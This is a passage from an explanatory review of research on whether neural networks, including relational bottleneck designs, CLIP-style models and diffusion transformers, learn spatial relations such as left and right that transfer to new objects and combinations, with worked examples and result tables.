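| The same, and the other two bottom objects differ | 80.8% | 54.0% | 53.6% | 95.5% |

The Relation Network did worse than the plain network, which doesn't apply a shared function to every pair. Since all the networks stopped training after 100,000 batches, the Relation Network may have been slow to learn rather than bad at transfer. The plain network scored 97.3% on the second task after training on 925 different objects (37 × 25), so an ordinary design can transfer well. But all four tasks are about sameness, and none requires a network to tell left from right.

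### Passing on only the relation

*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter constraint, the relational bottleneck, which is any mechanism that lets only relations between objects through to the part of the network that reasons about them. The usual way to compute a relation is an inner product, φ(a)·φ(b), where φ is a learned encoder.

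With one encoder for both objects, the order makes no difference. If φ(object) = (x, 1), the cup and table above give (2, 1)·(5, 1) = 11 either way round. Webb and colleagues point out that a second encoder, ψ, solves this. Let ψ(object) = (1, −x):

φ(cup)·ψ(table) = (2, 1)·(1, −5) = −3

φ(table)·ψ(cup) = (5, 1)·(1, −2) = 3

The part that receives −3 or 3 can't form a special rule for cups, because it has no information about what the objects are.

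One such design, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, keeps objects in a memory that its controller can't read directly, and the controller receives only a measure of how closely the current object matches earlier ones. In a test of patterns such as ABA (the first and third objects match), researchers withheld 95 of 100 objects from training. Only this network generalised well to the withheld objects, although most of the networks tested did well when training included all 100. The networks that didn't generalise well included a transformer, a Relation Network and a PrediNet, so PrediNet's built-in subtraction was not enough when it had only five objects to learn from.

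A bottleneck protects the reasoning part of the network, but the encoders still have to process the new object. If φ has learned to read positions from only five objects, it may misread the position of a sixth, and the comparison will then be wrong. To answer a question about a cup and a table, the network must also know which objects those are, so some information about identity must pass through or around the bottleneck. For ordered relations, the reported advantage is faster learning. The Abstractor, a related design, learned to sort objects by a greater-than relation much faster than a transformer did.

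### What older image networks seemed to show

Early tests encouraged the view that ordinary convolutional networks would not learn reusable spatial relations on their own. Haldekar and Ganesan (2017), in *Identifying Spatial Relations in Images using Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a classifier on ten types of object and tested it on five new ones. Accuracy fell from 100% in training to 69% in the test, but the test images also had new background colours, so the new objects may not explain the whole drop.

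Zhang, Wu and Du (2019), in *Challenge of Spatial Cognition for Deep Learning*, concluded that networks may fail at basic spatial tasks unless people build in suitable features, but their evidence was mixed. A network trained on regular polygons and circles judged left and right correctly for 99.5–100% of images with new shapes, which suggests that an ordinary network can learn a comparison that transfers, at least between simple shapes. Four networks did worse on front and back, scoring between 72.5% and 92.6%. In these drawings, the object behind shows a notch where the other covers it, so a network could have learned how the overlap looks for familiar shapes.

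### More objects or more arrangements?

Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, varied the number of objects directly. Their images are rows of ten pixels, and each object is a single pixel with a number for its category. They trained small transformers on these images and their captions in the same way as CLIP. Every category appeared alone in some training images, but five never appeared in a pair, so the models never saw those five in a spatial relation during training. The test used pairs of those five categories.

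Training on more categories raised accuracy on the new pairs, but showing each pair in more positions had little effect. Both changes add images, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a version with 4 × 4 images and 20 categories, the model chose the right caption for 98% of images with new pairs.

The researchers then worked out how a one-layer version of the model does this. The attention score for each object is partly due to its category and partly due to its position, and the second part rises steadily from one side of the image to the other. For illustration, suppose one head gives these scores:

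cup: 0.5 + 0.4x

table: 1 + 0.4x

With the cup at position 2 and the table at position 5, the scores are 1.3 and 3, so the head attends more to the table. If they swap places, the cup scores 2.5 and the table 1.8, so the head attends more to the cup. It attends more to the right-hand object both times, even though a table scores slightly higher than a cup at the same position. The ratio of the two attention weights depends only on the difference between the scores, so attention compares the positions as part of its normal operation. But if the cup is at 5 and the table at 4, the scores are 2.5 and 2.6, and the head attends more to the table even though it is on the left. The comparison therefore works across objects only to the extent that differences in position change the scores more than differences in identity do.

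Other heads attend more to the left-hand object. Each head writes the information it collects into the image's vector differently, so the vector can keep the two objects distinct. When Yamamoto and colleagues removed the part of the score that rises with position, accuracy on new pairs fell to about 50%. The model could still identify the two objects but not their order. Removing position from the information that the heads collect had the same effect, so the position-dependent scores are only part of the mechanism.

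This is a learned comparison that works for new pairs and that an intervention can switch off. Researchers have not yet isolated one in large vision-language models. However, it comes from a very simple setting, in which recognising an object means reading one number. When the captions were more varied, with two correct ones for each image ("X is on the left of Y" and "Y is on the right of X"), a one-layer text encoder failed to match both to the image, but a two-layer one succeeded.

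### Do separate codes appear with more variety?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied how variety changes the activations themselves. They trained image networks to name two properties of a single object, such as colour and shape, while withholding some combinations. They found three stages:

| Share of combinations in training | Properties in the activations | Accuracy on new combinations |
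|---|---|---|
| Under about 10% | Probes read them poorly | Near chance |
| About 25–75% | Probes read them fully, but they don't yet add up cleanly | 60–80% |
| Over about 75% | Sums of nearly perpendicular vectors (R² above 0.8) | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the last stage, an activation is close to colour + shape, and new combinations follow by arithmetic:

blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle

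Uselis and colleagues prove that if activations are exact sums of this kind and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per property value are enough to train a classifier that gets all the others right. Using an existing code therefore takes very few examples, but their networks needed most of the combinations to form it. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that such codes are also necessary for generalising to every combination.

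They also found that accuracy was still 60–80% lower on new combinations when the network was trained on four times as many images of the same combinations. That test was extreme, because each value appeared in only one combination. If every red object is a square and every square is red, the network can't learn which label refers to the colour, however many such images it is trained on.

These results concern properties of one object, so they don't show that a direction for "left of" would form in the same way. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that it might form differently, since a relation requires comparing positions, not just adding properties. In their models, variety produced a general rule for attention, and the researchers did not report a separate vector for "left of".

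The kind of variety matters too, and adding more of one kind can make transfer worse. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) tested how well transformers use words in new constructions. Accuracy was 3% with 10 different words of the relevant type in training and 93% with 90. Adding 90 new phrase patterns raised accuracy to 14% in the 10-word case but lowered it to 76% in the 90-word case.

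### Reading the relation separately or from an object's word

The form of the input can also determine which code a network learns. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained diffusion transformers to draw two coloured shapes from captions such as "red square above blue circle". These networks start from noise and remove it step by step, using attention to read the caption. The researchers changed only the text encoder, which supplies the vectors for the caption's words.

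With an encoder that gave each word a fixed random vector plus a signal for its position in the caption, the network learned to process the relation and the objects separately. One attention head uses the relation word to mark the region where the first object belongs, whatever its shape. A later head uses the shape words to fill in the marked places. Blocking the first head's access to the relation word lowered accuracy on relations from 67% to 33%. Without the position signals, accuracy was about 21%, because the network could not distinguish between captions that had the two objects swapped.

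The second encoder was T5, a pretrained language model that mixes information between words. Here the network took the relation mainly from the word for the second shape, and hiding the relation word had little effect. But a relation stored in an object's word isn't necessarily a conjunctive code. The researchers approximated the activation at the second shape's word as a sum:

h = second shape + its colour + first shape + relation

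This sum accounted for 73% of the variation. When the researchers subtracted the vector for "lower left" and added three times the vector for "lower right", the objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours. That comes close to a relation direction, although they found and tested it on the same three shapes.

The two networks differed more when the wording changed. The training captions never put "the" before an object ("circle", not "the circle"). These are the shares of images with the right relation, including results for a third encoder, CLIP's:

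| Caption | Random vectors | T5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "circle is left of square" | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| "circle is left of the square" | 86% | 50% | 78% |
| "circle left of the square" | 84% | 40% | 77% |
| "the circle is left of the square" | 83% | 53% | 79% |

With T5, adding "the" shifts the activation at the second shape's word along some of the relation directions, so the network draws the right shapes and colours but in the wrong places. Wang, Fan and Pan attribute this fragility to the network reading both the relation and the object from a single word. The CLIP results suggest that this isn't the full explanation, because the CLIP network also reads the relation mainly from the second shape's word and still performed well.

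The random encoder also has a built-in advantage, since an extra "the" shifts the other words' vectors by one place but can't change them. Even so, its accuracy on a stricter score fell from 76% to 61% when "the" came before both objects. The experiment also didn't withhold any shapes, so it measures robustness to wording, not transfer to new objects.

### Is variety enough?

The strongest evidence for doubt comes from Jeong, Uselis and colleagues' *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026). They trained diffusion models to draw a sphere in one of ten colours, at one of ten angles from a brown sphere, and withheld some of the 100 combinations. The models stayed accurate on combinations they had seen in training, but their accuracy on new ones fell as more were withheld. It fell faster for spatial relations than for counting or for pairing colours with shapes. Training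 on more images, up to 100,000, only partly helped. With half the combinations withheld, wrong colours tended to resemble the right ones and wrong counts were usually off by one, but wrong angles were scattered.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that these models need stronger built-in constraints, but they didn't test this for relations. The constraint they tried, placing objects on a grid in the training images, improved counting. Withholding combinations also reduces variety, so we would expect the same decline if variety is the main factor. The models received the ten angles as unrelated labels, without any information that neighbouring angles are similar.

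Models that represent objects separately still need varied training data. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) found that less varied training raised accuracy on familiar combinations and lowered it on new ones for every image encoder tested. Even a model given the "right" representation of the scene generalised notably worse when it was trained on a smaller share of the possible scenes.

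Much of the disagreement is about how much data a network should need. Webb and colleagues accept that large language models can acquire abstract relations from enough text, and they value the bottleneck because it works with few examples. Yamamoto and colleagues trained small transformers that learned a transferable comparison for left and right without a special relational module. The training data included every ordered pair of 15 categories, and each caption stated the relation. Web captions are much less helpful because they rarely mention spatial relations. A built-in constraint should therefore help most with relations that captions seldom mention and with objects that nearly always appear in the same arrangement.
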